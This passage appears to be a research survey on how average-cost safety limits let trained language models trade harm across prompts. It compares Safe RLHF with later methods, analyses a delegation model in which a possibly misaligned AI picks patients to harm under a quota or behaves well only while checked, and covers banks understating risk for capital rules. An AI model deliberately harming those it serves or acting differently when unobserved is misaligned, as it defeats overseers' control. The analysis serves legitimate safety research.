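| Baking question | Dangerous question | Average cost | Average of positive costs only | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | Refusal | −5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Padded answer | Refusal | −8 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Ordinary answer | Full instructions | 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Padded answer | Full instructions | −2.5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |

Under a limit of zero on the average cost, the best of these policies pads the baking answers with warnings and gives full instructions for the dangerous act. During training, safer baking answers lower the average cost, which lowers $\lambda$ and reduces the penalty for unsafe answers on every other prompt.

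Adding warnings to a cake recipe prevents no harm that could make up for the dangerous instructions, unlike avoiding a crash in the drone example. Dai and colleagues themselves call the average a surrogate for the goal of making every answer safe.

### A model that met the limit before training

Peng and colleagues tested a model that satisfied the average limit from the start. They selected training prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was below zero, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with Safe RLHF did little to remove the unsafe answers. In the runs they report in most detail, about a third of the answers in each batch of 128 were still unsafe at the end, compared with a few under their own method.

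The harm in this experiment was there before training, and the limit didn't require training to remove it, so the experiment doesn't show that training moved harm from one prompt to another. It does show that meeting the limit depends heavily on the mix of prompts. A developer could meet it just by adding harmless questions to the training set, without changing any of the model's answers. Dai and colleagues did the opposite when they added prompts that made their model give harmful answers, which may help explain their much better result.

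### Counting only positive costs

Peng and colleagues' remedy, rectified policy optimization, replaces each cost with $\max\{C(x,y),0\}$ before averaging. A safe answer then counts as zero, however safe it is. Since none of these numbers can be negative, their average is zero only if every answer is safe, so

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\max\{C(x,y),0\}\big] = 0$$

restores the goal that Dai and colleagues started from. In the baking example, the best policy that meets this limit gives an ordinary baking answer and refuses the dangerous request.

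At each training step, the algorithm uses cost to sort the answers into safe and unsafe. It trains on the safe ones for helpfulness alone and on the unsafe ones for a mixture of helpfulness and low cost. The weight on cost rises as long as any answers are unsafe and never falls, so safe answers can't lower the penalty for unsafe ones. Capping the weight keeps training stable but turns the ban on unsafe answers into a heavy penalty, which an answer's helpfulness could still outweigh if it were great enough.

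The table compares this method with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains for helpfulness and safety in separate stages. The evaluations with the learned cost score and with GPT-4o, another language model, used largely different sets of prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Unsafe, by cost score | Unsafe, by GPT-4o | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 56.0% | 76.3% | – |
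| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% | 48.8% | −0.71 |
| | SACPO | −8.32 | 19.3% | 40.5% | −0.19 |
| | Positive costs only | −13.85 | 3.9% | 28.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | No safety training | 7.51 | 58.4% | 78.0% | – |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23.3% | 54.1% | −1.20 |
| | SACPO | 4.12 | 46.3% | 75.1% | +2.90 |
| | Positive costs only | −12.43 | 8.5% | 31.4% | +0.16 |

Both Safe RLHF models had an average cost far below the limit of zero, yet the Llama model still gave an unsafe answer to almost one prompt in four. Counting only positive costs in training reduced the number of unsafe answers compared with Safe RLHF, by about 60% according to the cost score and about 40% according to GPT-4o. Some of the gain may come from other differences in training. For Alpaca-7B, the Safe RLHF baseline was the published model from the first of Dai and colleagues' three rounds.

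### When the harm score is wrong

A limit on every answer is only as reliable as the score used to decide which answers are safe. Peng and colleagues used the same cost model to train their Alpaca-7B model and to judge it, and found 3.9% of its answers unsafe. With GPT-4o as the judge, the figure was 28%, but most of the prompts in that evaluation came from other datasets, on which Peng and colleagues considered the cost model potentially inaccurate. The gap therefore reflects both errors in the score and the model's weaker performance on unfamiliar prompts. Dai and colleagues' tests also suggest that the score is less accurate on harder prompts. Their cost model classified 95.6% of test answers correctly in the first round, but only about 85% in the later rounds, when the data included prompts chosen to elicit unsafe answers.

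*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) traces some of the errors to how the cost model learns. A set of $k$ answers provides $k$ safe-or-unsafe labels but $k(k-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons. When both answers in a pair are safe, the comparison still pushes up the cost of the slightly less safe one. With as few as five answers, this can give a safe answer a positive cost. Pandit and colleagues also found that the score depends more on words than on meaning. For example, the cost model gave an unsafe rating to an answer that told a novelist to have a character without a lockpick call a locksmith.

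They trained a classifier on the labels alone and compared it with the older cost model on 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model. The older model passed 94 answers as safe, of which human experts judged 8 to be unsafe. The classifier passed 786, of which they judged 72 to be unsafe. The classifier therefore rejects far fewer good answers, but roughly 9% of the answers passed by each model were unsafe. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because a Safe RLHF cost model passed 91% of a Safe RLHF model's answers in Peng and colleagues' test, compared with 9% here.

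Correcting false alarms matters for safety as well as helpfulness. If harmless answers get inflated harm scores, training may focus on rewording them, while harmful answers with low scores go unpenalized.

### What later limits forbid

Several later methods keep the average and change how training enforces it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with the fact that a developer can only estimate the average from a sample. They train the model under a deliberately pessimistic estimate, then test it on prompts they have set aside. The test computes an upper bound from the average cost $\bar C$ and the standard deviation $s$ of $m$ answers:

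$$\bar C + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m} ,$$

where $t$ depends on the required confidence. If the bound exceeds the limit, the algorithm returns no model at all. This protects against a lucky sample but not against compensation. With 500 answers at a cost of −10 and 500 at a cost of 5, the 95% upper bound is about −2.1, so a model that is unsafe half the time passes a test against a limit of zero. Testing more prompts only brings the bound closer to −2.5.

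Pandit and colleagues replace Safe RLHF's changing multiplier with a fixed penalty, $\lambda\max\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]-d,\,0\}$, where $d$ is now the highest average cost allowed. The formula resembles Peng and colleagues', but it takes the average before replacing negative values with zero. With a limit of zero and costs of −10 and 5, Peng and colleagues' version gives 2.5 and this one gives 0. Pandit and colleagues state that they enforce safety "in expectation (not per-sample)" because a limit on every answer would make training brittle.

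Their classifier's scores lie between 0 and 1, which restricts compensation in another way. A safe answer can't score below zero, so it can offset at most the limit, $d$. If harmful answers score close to 1 and $d$ is 0.05, at most about 5% of answers can be harmful. The limit then works much like a chance constraint, but it still allows all of those harmful answers to be about one subject, such as self-harm.

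A different approach compares the whole distribution of costs with that of the model before safety training. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, aim for first-order stochastic dominance. Applied to costs, this means that the new model's mildest answer is no more harmful than the old model's mildest, its median answer no more harmful than the old median, and so on up to the worst. With $Q(q)$ for the cost below which a fraction $q$ of answers fall, their training constraint is

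$$\int_0^1 \max\{Q_{\text{old}}(q)-Q_{\text{new}}(q),\,0\}\,dq \ge \kappa .$$

This integral counts improvements and ignores deterioration. Suppose half of the old model's answers have a cost score of −5 and half have 5, while the new model's scores are −30 and 10. The integral is 12.5, which meets the requirement at $\kappa = 10$, the value used in the experiments, although the worse half of the answers has become more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee needs such deterioration to vanish, and report that it typically shrinks towards zero by the end of training. Their method can also put more weight on the worst answers. When they weighted only the upper tail, 97% of answers were safe by the cost score, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. Two of the other six weightings did no better than Safe RLHF.

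Even complete dominance doesn't stop a model from shifting harm between prompts, because the distribution pools all of them. The model could answer a teenager's question about drugs more dangerously and a chemist's more safely, and the distribution would stay the same if the two answers' costs swapped.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies a limit without retraining the model. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the method selects the one with the highest $R - \lambda C$. Chittepu and colleagues choose $\lambda$ in advance so that the average cost on a small set of calibration prompts just meets the limit. The answer to one user then no longer depends on what others ask, but the same $\lambda$ applies to everyone, and it depends on the mix of calibration prompts. If 90% of those prompts are harmless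 questions whose answers have a cost of −5 and 10% are dangerous ones whose answers have a cost of 5, the average is −4 and a limit of zero requires no penalty. With the same answers, a group of users who asked dangerous questions 60% of the time would face an average cost of 1, which is over the limit. Chittepu and colleagues warn about such mismatches and suggest a more cautious choice of $\lambda$, but they have not analyzed it.

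A designer can count only positive costs or return to a limit on every answer. Kim, Kim and colleagues take the second approach with SafeDPO. They derive a formula for the best policy under the original safety objective, then train on an equivalent objective that doesn't need the extra scoring models. However, forbidding transfers did not guarantee better results. In Chittepu and colleagues' inference-time experiments, Safe RLHF balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than SafeDPO.

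### Whether harm goes where it earns the most

In theory, a model trained under an average limit should concentrate harm on the prompts where harm raises reward most. Chittepu and colleagues' work on inference-time limits gives the formula for the best policy, which also includes a penalty of strength $\beta$ for straying from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(x,y)-\lambda C(x,y)}{\beta}\Big) .$$

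Suppose $\lambda = 0.6$, the value they found for Llama 3.2-3B, $\beta = 1$ for simplicity, and the original model is equally likely to give a safe answer or an unsafe one whose cost is 10 higher. Training lowers the unsafe answer's probability to 12% if its reward is 4 higher than the safe answer's, but raises it to 88% if its reward is 8 higher. Counting only positive costs would stop safe prompts from lowering $\lambda$, but wherever the penalty is finite, the remaining harm would follow the same pattern.

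The experiments don't show that trained models behave this way, and Peng and colleagues' results suggest that theirs did not. Their Alpaca-7B model met the average limit and was more helpful than the Safe RLHF model. A Safe RLHF model that gave unsafe answers only where they added the most helpfulness should have been at least as helpful, because its limit is looser, unless the penalty for straying from the original model explains the difference. At least some of its unsafe answers were probably ordinary failures that did not make it more helpful.

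*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* provides some indirect evidence on whether such models trade harm for helpfulness. Chittepu and colleagues compared a Safe RLHF model with the same model before safety training, prompt by prompt. The Safe RLHF model's answers were safe 96% of the time when they scored higher on helpfulness than the earlier model's, but only 61% of the time when they scored lower. One might expect the reverse if the model had been trading harm for helpfulness. But the earlier model was unsafe 45% of the time, and it may have scored higher on some prompts because it gave fuller harmful instructions, which would make those the prompts where harm raises the helpfulness score most.

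A direct test would compare safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt to measure how much reward each unit of harm adds. Researchers could then train one model under a limit on average harm and another under a limit on the harm in every answer, and check whether the first model's extra harm falls mainly on the prompts where each unit of harm adds the most reward. If it does, better optimization will concentrate the harm further. If the harm is spread without regard to reward, more training on the prompts where the model fails may remove much of it, even under an average limit.

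## An AI that decides who fills a treatment quota

The optimizers so far all pursued the reward their designers chose. Even a language model that offsets a harmful answer to one prompt with a very safe answer to another is doing what its training objective rewards. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, June 2026) drops the assumption that the AI pursues the designer's chosen reward. In its model, a designer decides how many patients to treat, and an AI decides which ones. The AI knows more than the designer, and its objective may be the exact opposite of the designer's.

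### The quota and the information

A treatment helps some patients and harms others. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the treatment helps and −1 if it harms, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The designer sorts patients into groups, such as age groups, and knows the share $p$ of each group that would benefit, but not which patients would. The AI also sees scans, genetic markers or notes, and knows exactly how these relate to whether a patient would benefit.

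The designer has two controls. The first is a quota $r$, the share of the group that the AI must treat. An auditor can check it by counting. The second is a pair of limits on how informative the AI's inputs may be. Whatever the AI sees about a patient, that patient's chance of benefiting has to lie between them:

$$\tau_{\min} \;\le\; \mathbb{P}(\text{benefit}\mid\text{inputs}) \;\le\; \tau_{\max}, \qquad \tau_{\min}\le p\le\tau_{\max}.$$

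Limits of 0 and 1 allow perfect information, and limits that both equal $p$ make the inputs useless. If a share $q$ of the treated patients benefit, the average payoff per member of the group is

$$r\,q - r\,(1-q) = r\,(2q-1).$$

The quota fixes $r$ and leaves $q$ to the AI. An aligned AI makes $q$ as high as its information allows, and a misaligned one makes it as low as possible. The designer doesn't know which kind of AI it is, or how informative the inputs are within the limits. Fudenberg and Liang therefore calculate a best case and a worst case, and the designer gives the worst case a weight of $\eta$ and the best case $1-\eta$. If the inputs are as informative as the limits allow, $\eta$ works like the probability that the AI is misaligned.

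Take a group of 100 patients in which 50 would benefit, with a quota of 50 and perfect information.

| Who chooses the 50 patients | Patients helped | Patients harmed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | 50 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Lottery | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Misaligned AI | 0 | 50 | −0.5 |

An auditor who counts treatments finds 50 in every row.

### Why a smaller quota doesn't improve the odds

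If the designer lowers the quota to 20 patients, an aligned AI earns 0.2 and a misaligned one loses 0.2. Each place removed from the quota leaves one fewer patient for an aligned AI to help or a misaligned AI to harm. On a graph with the worst case on one axis and the best case on the other, the possible quotas form a straight line. One end is the distrust point, where the designer ignores the AI and treats everyone or no one, whichever is better on average. The other end is the reliance point, where an aligned AI can help the most.

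Fudenberg and Liang prove that the best available combinations form such a line in every group, as long as the information could change the decision for some patients. With perfect information, the slope is always −1, so each unit of possible gain comes with one unit of possible loss. The quota changes the size of the possible gain and loss but not their ratio. A designer who puts more than half the weight on the worst case should therefore not use the AI, and one who puts less than half on it should choose the reliance point.

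### Hiding who would be harmed

Limiting the AI's information can improve the odds. Suppose it can still learn from its inputs that a patient is certain to benefit, but never that a patient's chance of benefiting is below one in three. In the group of 100, it can then identify at most 25 certain beneficiaries. The other 75 look identical to it, though the treatment would help 25 of them and harm 50. With a quota of 25, an aligned AI treats the certain beneficiaries, while a misaligned one has to pick at random from the other 75, so on average a third of the patients it treats still benefit.

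| Quota | Information | Aligned AI | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Perfect | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 25% | Perfect | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 25% | No chance of benefit below 1/3 | +0.25 | −0.083 |
| 8.3% | Perfect | +0.083 | −0.083 |

At a quota of 25%, the restriction cuts the worst-case loss by two thirds and leaves the best case unchanged. Restricting information can therefore substitute for lowering the quota. Limiting the loss to 0.083 with the quota alone would require lowering the quota to 8.3%, which would also cut the best case by two thirds. However, under the restriction, 25 patients who would benefit are hidden among the 75, so the best case can no longer reach 0.5. By Fudenberg and Liang's formulas, this design is the best one for a designer with $\eta = 9/16$, who would reject the AI if quotas were the only safeguard.

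The restriction is one-sided because helping and harming patients require different information. When less than half of a group would benefit from treatment, the designer's default is to treat no one, so an aligned AI is useful for finding exceptions. Clear evidence of benefit lets it find them with a small quota, which also limits the damage if the AI is misaligned. Clear evidence of harm mainly helps a misaligned AI choose patients whom treatment would harm. The designer should therefore leave $\tau_{\max}$ at 1, and should also raise $\tau_{\min}$ unless the weight on the worst case is low. When most patients would benefit, the default is to treat everyone, and an aligned AI is useful for finding patients to spare. The designer should then allow conclusive evidence of harm but limit evidence of benefit, which a misaligned AI could use to deny treatment to those who need it.

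A designer might ban some inputs, merge categories or add noise. Fudenberg and Liang leave open how to derive these limits from real data. This is a serious gap, because the designer has to be sure that no combination of inputs singles out patients whose chance of benefiting is below one in three, without knowing how the inputs relate to benefit. A capable AI may also be able to reconstruct a banned variable from the remaining ones.

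### Which groups to hand over first

As a designer accepts more worst-case risk, the AI should first take over the groups with the most uncertain outcomes, where $p$ is closest to one half. Fudenberg and Liang use three age groups as an example. The payoffs below assume perfect information and a quota equal to $p$. The last column, calculated from their formulas, gives the weight on the worst case at which the designer stops using the AI even with the best limits on information.

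| Age group | Share who would benefit | Payoff without the AI | Aligned AI | Misaligned AI | Stop using the AI at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | 0 | 0.44 | −0.44 | $\eta$ = 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.10 | $\eta$ = 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 | $\eta$ = 0.56 |

With perfect information, the possible gain equals the possible loss in every group, so the order must come from the limits on information. The lower limit can never exceed $p$, because the patients' chances have to average out to $p$. The most a designer can do is make a misaligned AI's choices almost random. In a group where less than half would benefit, treating a random patient costs $1-2p$ on average, while treating a certain beneficiary gains 1. Using the AI at least a little is worthwhile if

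$$(1-\eta)\times 1 \;>\; \eta\,(1-2p) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \eta < \frac{1}{2(1-p)} .$$

Treating a random patient over 75 causes a loss of 0.8, so little protection is possible in that group. For patients aged 18 to 39, the loss is only 0.11. In the 40 to 75 group, the corresponding mistake is leaving a random patient untreated, which causes a loss of 0.4.

In a group split exactly in half, a random treatment does no harm on average, so under the formula the AI is worth using unless it is certain to be misaligned. But little is at stake. At $\eta = 0.9$, the best design lets the AI treat about 5% of the group and is worth less than 0.003 per patient.

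The order also depends on how much harm counts relative to benefit. If harming a patient counted 1.5 times as much as helping one, treatment would be worthwhile only above a 60% chance of benefit, and the 40–75 group would come first.

### What the total does and doesn't bound

In most of the earlier cases, the budget bounded total risk however the planner divided it, as long as the planner measured risk correctly. Here only the AI knows which treatments will do harm, so the designer has to budget something an auditor can count, such as the share of people treated. A quota of 50% guarantees only that the treatment harms no more than half the group, and it harms that many if every treatment is a mistake.

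Even so, the quota is worth having. Without one, a misaligned AI could treat all the patients over 75 whom the treatment would harm, for a payoff of −0.9 instead of −0.1. In the 40–75 group, the quota helps because it is an exact number and not just a maximum. The treatment would harm only 30% of the group, so an AI that has to treat 70% must also help another 40%, which gives the payoff of 0.10 in the table. With a maximum of 70%, it could stop after harming the 30%, and the payoff would be −0.30.

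The first version of the paper, by Fudenberg and Liang (2025), had no quotas. The AI reported how benefit depended on the inputs, and the designer treated everyone whose reported chance of benefiting was at least one half. Suppose 40% of patients would benefit, and an input identifies exactly those patients. A misaligned AI can report that none of them would benefit and that two thirds of the other 60% would. This matches the known average, since $0.6 \times 2/3 = 0.4$, but the designer then treats the 60% whom the treatment harms. A quota of 40% would reduce the loss from 0.6 to 0.4, because the AI could no longer change how many patients the designer treats.

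Restricting the AI's information can also limit how many people are affected, even without a quota. If 25% of patients would benefit and the AI's only input separates 1% of patients from the rest, a false report can lead the designer to mistreat at most that 1%, because no report consistent with the 25% average could justify treating the other 99%. The same restriction protects far less if half the patients would benefit, because the AI could then get the designer to treat either the 1% or the 99%.

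### Quotas for hiring managers

Fudenberg and Liang consider the hiring model in Frankel's *Selecting Applicants* (2021) the closest to theirs in the literature on delegation. In Frankel's model, a firm sees every applicant's test result but relies on a manager to interview them. The manager cares about quality but also has personal preferences. The total number of hires is fixed, and the firm sets the share of applicants to accept at each test result. For example, the manager might have to reject everyone in the lowest quarter of the scale and accept 10%, 25% and 50% of those in the other three quarters.

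The working version, Frankel (2019), derives the best shares by making the last applicant accepted equally good, on average, at every test result. This resembles the equal-price rule for dividing risk. Hiring should follow the test more closely if the manager is more biased, and the manager should get more freedom if they judge applicants better.

These quotas work because the manager's favorites are, on average, the better applicants. Frankel notes that if the manager consistently preferred the worse ones, the firm would do better to choose at random. A misaligned AI is in this position, since a lottery beats it by 0.5 in the group split in half. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2011) proves that a strict grading curve can likewise protect a school against teachers who are too harsh or too generous, even the worst type, provided that they all want better students to get higher grades.

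Evidence from real firms suggests that managers' judgment is imperfect, but it shows no sign of outright opposition. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2016) studied 15 firms that introduced job tests for low-skilled service workers. Hires were worse on average under managers who appeared to overrule the tests more often, which suggests bias or error.

Frankel's firm can also gain by withholding information, though for a different reason. It can hide the test results, ask the manager to rate every applicant, and compare the ratings with the hidden scores. If the ratings don't relate to the scores as honest ratings would, the firm hires at random. In Frankel's model, only honest ratings pass, so this check would stop even a hostile manager from doing worse than a lottery. But the firm has to know in advance how honest ratings relate to the scores, and Fudenberg and Liang's designer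 doesn't have that knowledge about the AI's inputs.

### If someone checks the outcomes

Fudenberg and Liang's designer makes one decision and never examines individual choices or sees results. There are no limits during operation that could stop the AI partway through. With perfect information in the group split in half, a single visible outcome would reveal whether the AI is misaligned. Even if the lowest chance of benefit a patient can appear to have is one in three, a misaligned AI that kept trying to do harm would have less than one chance in 50,000 of producing ten good results in a row.

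The model therefore fits treatments whose effects take years to appear, or cases where nobody can tell how a patient would have done without treatment. It also fits an AI that chooses well while people are checking and badly afterwards. Fudenberg and Liang leave repeated decisions to future work. With repeated decisions, using the AI early would provide evidence about its alignment but risk early harm. Fudenberg and Liang also cite a proposal by Chen and colleagues (2024) to mix tests with real tasks so that the AI can't tell them apart.

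Another assumption is that the designer knows exactly how many patients would benefit. If the designer sets a quota of 50% but only 30% would benefit, even an aligned AI has to harm 20% of the group, and its payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Letting the AI treat fewer patients would solve this, but would remove the protection that an exact quota provides in groups where most patients benefit.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2025) consider systems between perfectly aligned and completely opposed, and argue that it can be rational to delegate a particular task to a moderately misaligned AI. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) still assume a hostile adviser, but limit how far its advice can move the decision-maker's beliefs instead of limiting what it sees.

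The assumption of total opposition matters more in some groups than in others. An AI that ignored patients' welfare would choose roughly at random. In the group split in half, that gives a payoff of 0, far better than the worst case of −0.5. Among patients over 75, with a quota of 10%, it gives −0.08, almost as bad as the −0.10 from an AI trying to do harm.

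## Banks that estimate the risks that set their own capital requirements

A bank regulator can count a bank's loans, but it also needs to know how likely each borrower is to default, and the bank usually knows more about that. Since 2007, regulators in many countries have let large banks estimate these probabilities themselves, and the estimates determine how much capital each bank must hold. Capital is funding from a bank's owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Most banks would rather hold less of it per loan, because the same capital can then support more lending.

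### From an estimate to a capital requirement

The first Basel accord, in 1988, sorted assets into a few groups with fixed risk weights. A company loan had a weight of 100% and the requirement was 8% of risk-weighted assets, so a bank needed €8 of capital for every €100 it lent, whether the company was solid or shaky. Basel II kept a similar standard approach but let banks apply to use internal ratings instead. Under internal ratings, the bank estimates each borrower's probability of default (PD) over the next year, and a formula turns this into a capital requirement. Leaving out an adjustment for the length of the loan and a small scaling factor, the capital per euro lent is

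$$K = L\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{PD})+\sqrt{\rho}\;\Phi^{-1}(0.999)}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)-\mathrm{PD}\right].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, $L$ is the share of the loan that the bank loses in a default, and $\rho$ is a correlation, set by the regulator, that describes how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together. The term with $\Phi$ is the share of borrowers who would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. The requirement therefore works like a chance constraint with a safety budget of 0.1%, except that the bank supplies the main risk estimate. The regulator fixes $L$ at 45% in the basic version, while banks using the advanced version estimate it too.

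Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) calculate in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* that €100 of unsecured lending requires €5.19 of capital at a probability of default of 0.38%, the median in their data, and €6.09 at 0.54%. A bank that reports 0.38% when the true figure is 0.54% therefore frees 90 cents of capital per €100 lent, enough to support another €17 of similar loans.

### Estimates that count and estimates that don't

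German banks moved to internal ratings one loan portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved their models. During the transition, a bank had to report estimated probabilities of default for all these portfolios, but only the estimates for approved portfolios affected its capital requirements. Behn and colleagues compared approved portfolios with those still awaiting approval at the 45 German banks that adopted internal ratings, using the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012.

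| | PD sets the capital requirement | PD has no effect on capital |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly loan observations | 237,985 | 59,000 |
| Average reported PD | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The estimates that set capital were too low in each of the five years, including the recovery after the financial crisis, so the recession can't explain the gap. Differences between borrowers don't explain it either. When one company borrowed from two banks in the same year, the reported probability of default was 22% to 29% lower where it set capital. Banks also had to start with their best-tested models, which should have made those estimates more accurate.

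The understatement was largest for the loans that looked safest, where a small cut in the PD saves the most capital.

| Loans, by reported PD | Actual defaults relative to reported PD | Required capital per €100, reported PD | Required capital per €100, actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 9 times | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| Second quarter | 4.5 times | €3.9 | €7.8 |
| Third quarter | 2.7 times | €6.7 | €9.4 |
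| Highest quarter | 1.2 times | €13.5 | €14.3 |

If the formula had used actual default rates, the capital requirement for all unsecured lending in the sample would have been €34.7 billion (76%) higher. In the lowest quarter, the average reported probability of default was 0.06%, which the formula translates into a once-in-a-thousand-years default rate of about 2.3%. With the actual average of 0.53%, the formula gives about a 4% chance of a default rate that high in any given year.

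Sorting loans by their reported PD exaggerates this pattern. Even if all errors were random, the lowest group would collect the estimates that happened to be too low, as in the optimizer's curse. But then the highest group should contain overestimates and the average across all loans should be about right, and neither was true.

It is harder to tell whether anyone understated the risk on purpose. The best evidence is that banks charged higher interest on loans whose estimated probability of default (PD) affected their capital requirements, even when lending to the same company in the same year. This suggests that the banks knew these loans were riskier than they reported. However, Behn and colleagues had to infer the interest rates from other records, and could do so for only about 12,000 observations.

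They also consider a winner's curse, in which the bank with the most optimistic model wins the loan and unintentionally reports too low a PD. The timing of the errors fits this explanation. PDs did not fall when existing loans moved to the new system, but they understated default rates by 0.8 to 1 percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. The same timing would result if loan officers left unfavorable impressions out of new assessments. The interest rates count against the winner's curse as the main cause, because a bank that honestly thought a borrower was safer would have competed by charging less.

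Behn and colleagues' comparison is strong evidence that linking default probabilities to capital requirements made the probabilities banks reported less accurate. It is weaker evidence that banks intended this, and the paper doesn't allege fraud.

### Different estimates for the same loan

Large companies often borrow from a group of banks that share one loan. Each bank must estimate the same borrower's probability of default (PD), so their estimates should be similar. In *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) compared each bank's PD with the median for the same loan in the same quarter, using confidential US data on 14,870 such loans and 15 banks from 2010 to 2013. One bank's PDs averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it.

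Banks can honestly disagree about risk, and *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, traces differences in their estimates to their models and private information as well as their incentives. But Plosser and Santos found that when a bank's ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets was one percentage point lower, its estimated probabilities of default (PDs) were about 0.07 percentage points lower. Lower PDs alone would produce the opposite pattern, because they reduce risk-weighted assets and so raise the ratio.

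The relationship also held within a single bank over time, so permanent differences between banks in skill or appetite for risk can't explain it. Selection could explain it if banks with little capital joined only the loans they considered unusually safe. To check this, Plosser and Santos looked only at new loans and the banks that had arranged them, because those banks have other reasons to take part. The relationship was stronger in this group, and also stronger for private companies, where less public information is available to contradict a bank's estimate. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), reaches the same main conclusions.

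This design deals with selection better than the German one, but it can't show how accurate the estimates were, because it compares them with each other and not with actual defaults. If all 15 banks had understated a risk equally, the comparison would not have revealed it. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period in which their PDs did not yet set their capital requirements.

The two studies differ on which borrowers' risk banks understate most. Behn and colleagues found the largest understatement for safe borrowers. They attribute it to the shape of the capital formula, in which a small cut to a low probability of default (PD) saves a lot of capital. Plosser and Santos found that understatement was most strongly linked to bank capital for risky borrowers. They attribute this to the same shape, because a high PD needs a larger cut to save as much. Since the formula's shape can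 explain either pattern, it doesn't make either one good evidence that banks understate risk intentionally.

### When understatement grows

Banks also estimate the risk of their trading portfolios, using value-at-risk (VaR). If a bank honestly reports its daily VaR at the 1% level, its losses should exceed that figure on about one trading day in a hundred, called an exception. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR but have about as many exceptions, so the number of exceptions tests the honesty and quality of the report separately from the bank's appetite for risk.

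Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted exceptions at 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. Banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, close to the expected 0.63, but the rate varied widely over the period. It was 0.09 before 2007, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 afterwards.

When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. Begley and colleagues estimate that this corresponds to understating VaR by about 20%. The effect was larger at banks with big trading operations and after a fall in the bank's share price, when raising new capital is hardest. In the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same difference in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions, compared with about one in other quarters. The reports were least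 reliable when capital was scarcest and the shadow price of the limit, and so the reward for a low estimate, was highest.

Banks may also have understated their risk unintentionally, since those badly prepared for the crisis may have had both poor models and large losses that reduced their equity. To separate this from deliberate understatement, Begley and colleagues used the penalties for exceptions. A bank's capital requirement for trading is roughly its ten-day VaR times a multiplier. The multiplier is 3 for up to four exceptions in a year. From five exceptions, the bank faces closer scrutiny and the multiplier rises, reaching 4 at ten. A bank just below five exceptions therefore has a strong reason to avoid another, but that reason weakens once it has reached five.

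Banks on course to cross the line averaged 2.48 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.50 for those on course to stay just below it. Model quality probably doesn't change abruptly at that point, so the gap makes deliberate understatement of risk more plausible. It doesn't rule out error, because the group above the line had only 24 quarterly observations, and a bank with a bad model tends to have many exceptions both before and after it crosses.

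Banks can report less risk without falsifying any number, by choosing how they estimate it. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that reported trading risk varies with the simulation method, the holding period and the amount of past data a bank uses, and that banks with low equity choose less conservative methods.

### Why regulators still use internal models

Fixed risk weights ignore information that banks have. Under the 1988 rules, a bank could earn more by lending to riskier companies with the same risk weight, without needing more capital. Internal ratings were meant to remove that incentive, and they partly worked. Behn and colleagues found that the approved models were slightly better than the unapproved ones at predicting which borrowers would default, and that banks using internal ratings expanded lending most to borrowers with low probabilities of default.

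Their figures also allow a rough comparison with a fixed requirement of €8 per €100. Actual defaults implied requirements of €6.1, €7.8, €9.4 and €14.3 for the four groups of loans, from safest to riskiest. The fixed requirement was closer than the banks' figures for the three safer groups, but far too low for the riskiest, where the banks' figure of €13.5 was nearly right. The banks ranked the groups correctly but got the overall level wrong, which is a reason to use their rankings and set the level independently.

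### Penalties, fixed parameters and floors

The penalty for exceptions is too weak to deter under-reporting on its own. Suppose a bank reports 80% of its true VaR. If its returns are normally distributed, it will have about eight exceptions a year, which raises its multiplier from 3 to 3.75. Its requirement is then $3.75 \times 0.8 = 3$ times its true VaR, the same as for an honest bank. The penalty cancels the saving from then on, but the bank keeps what it saved while the exceptions accumulated. The rest of the deterrent has to come from extra scrutiny and the risk that the regulator withdraws permission to use the model.

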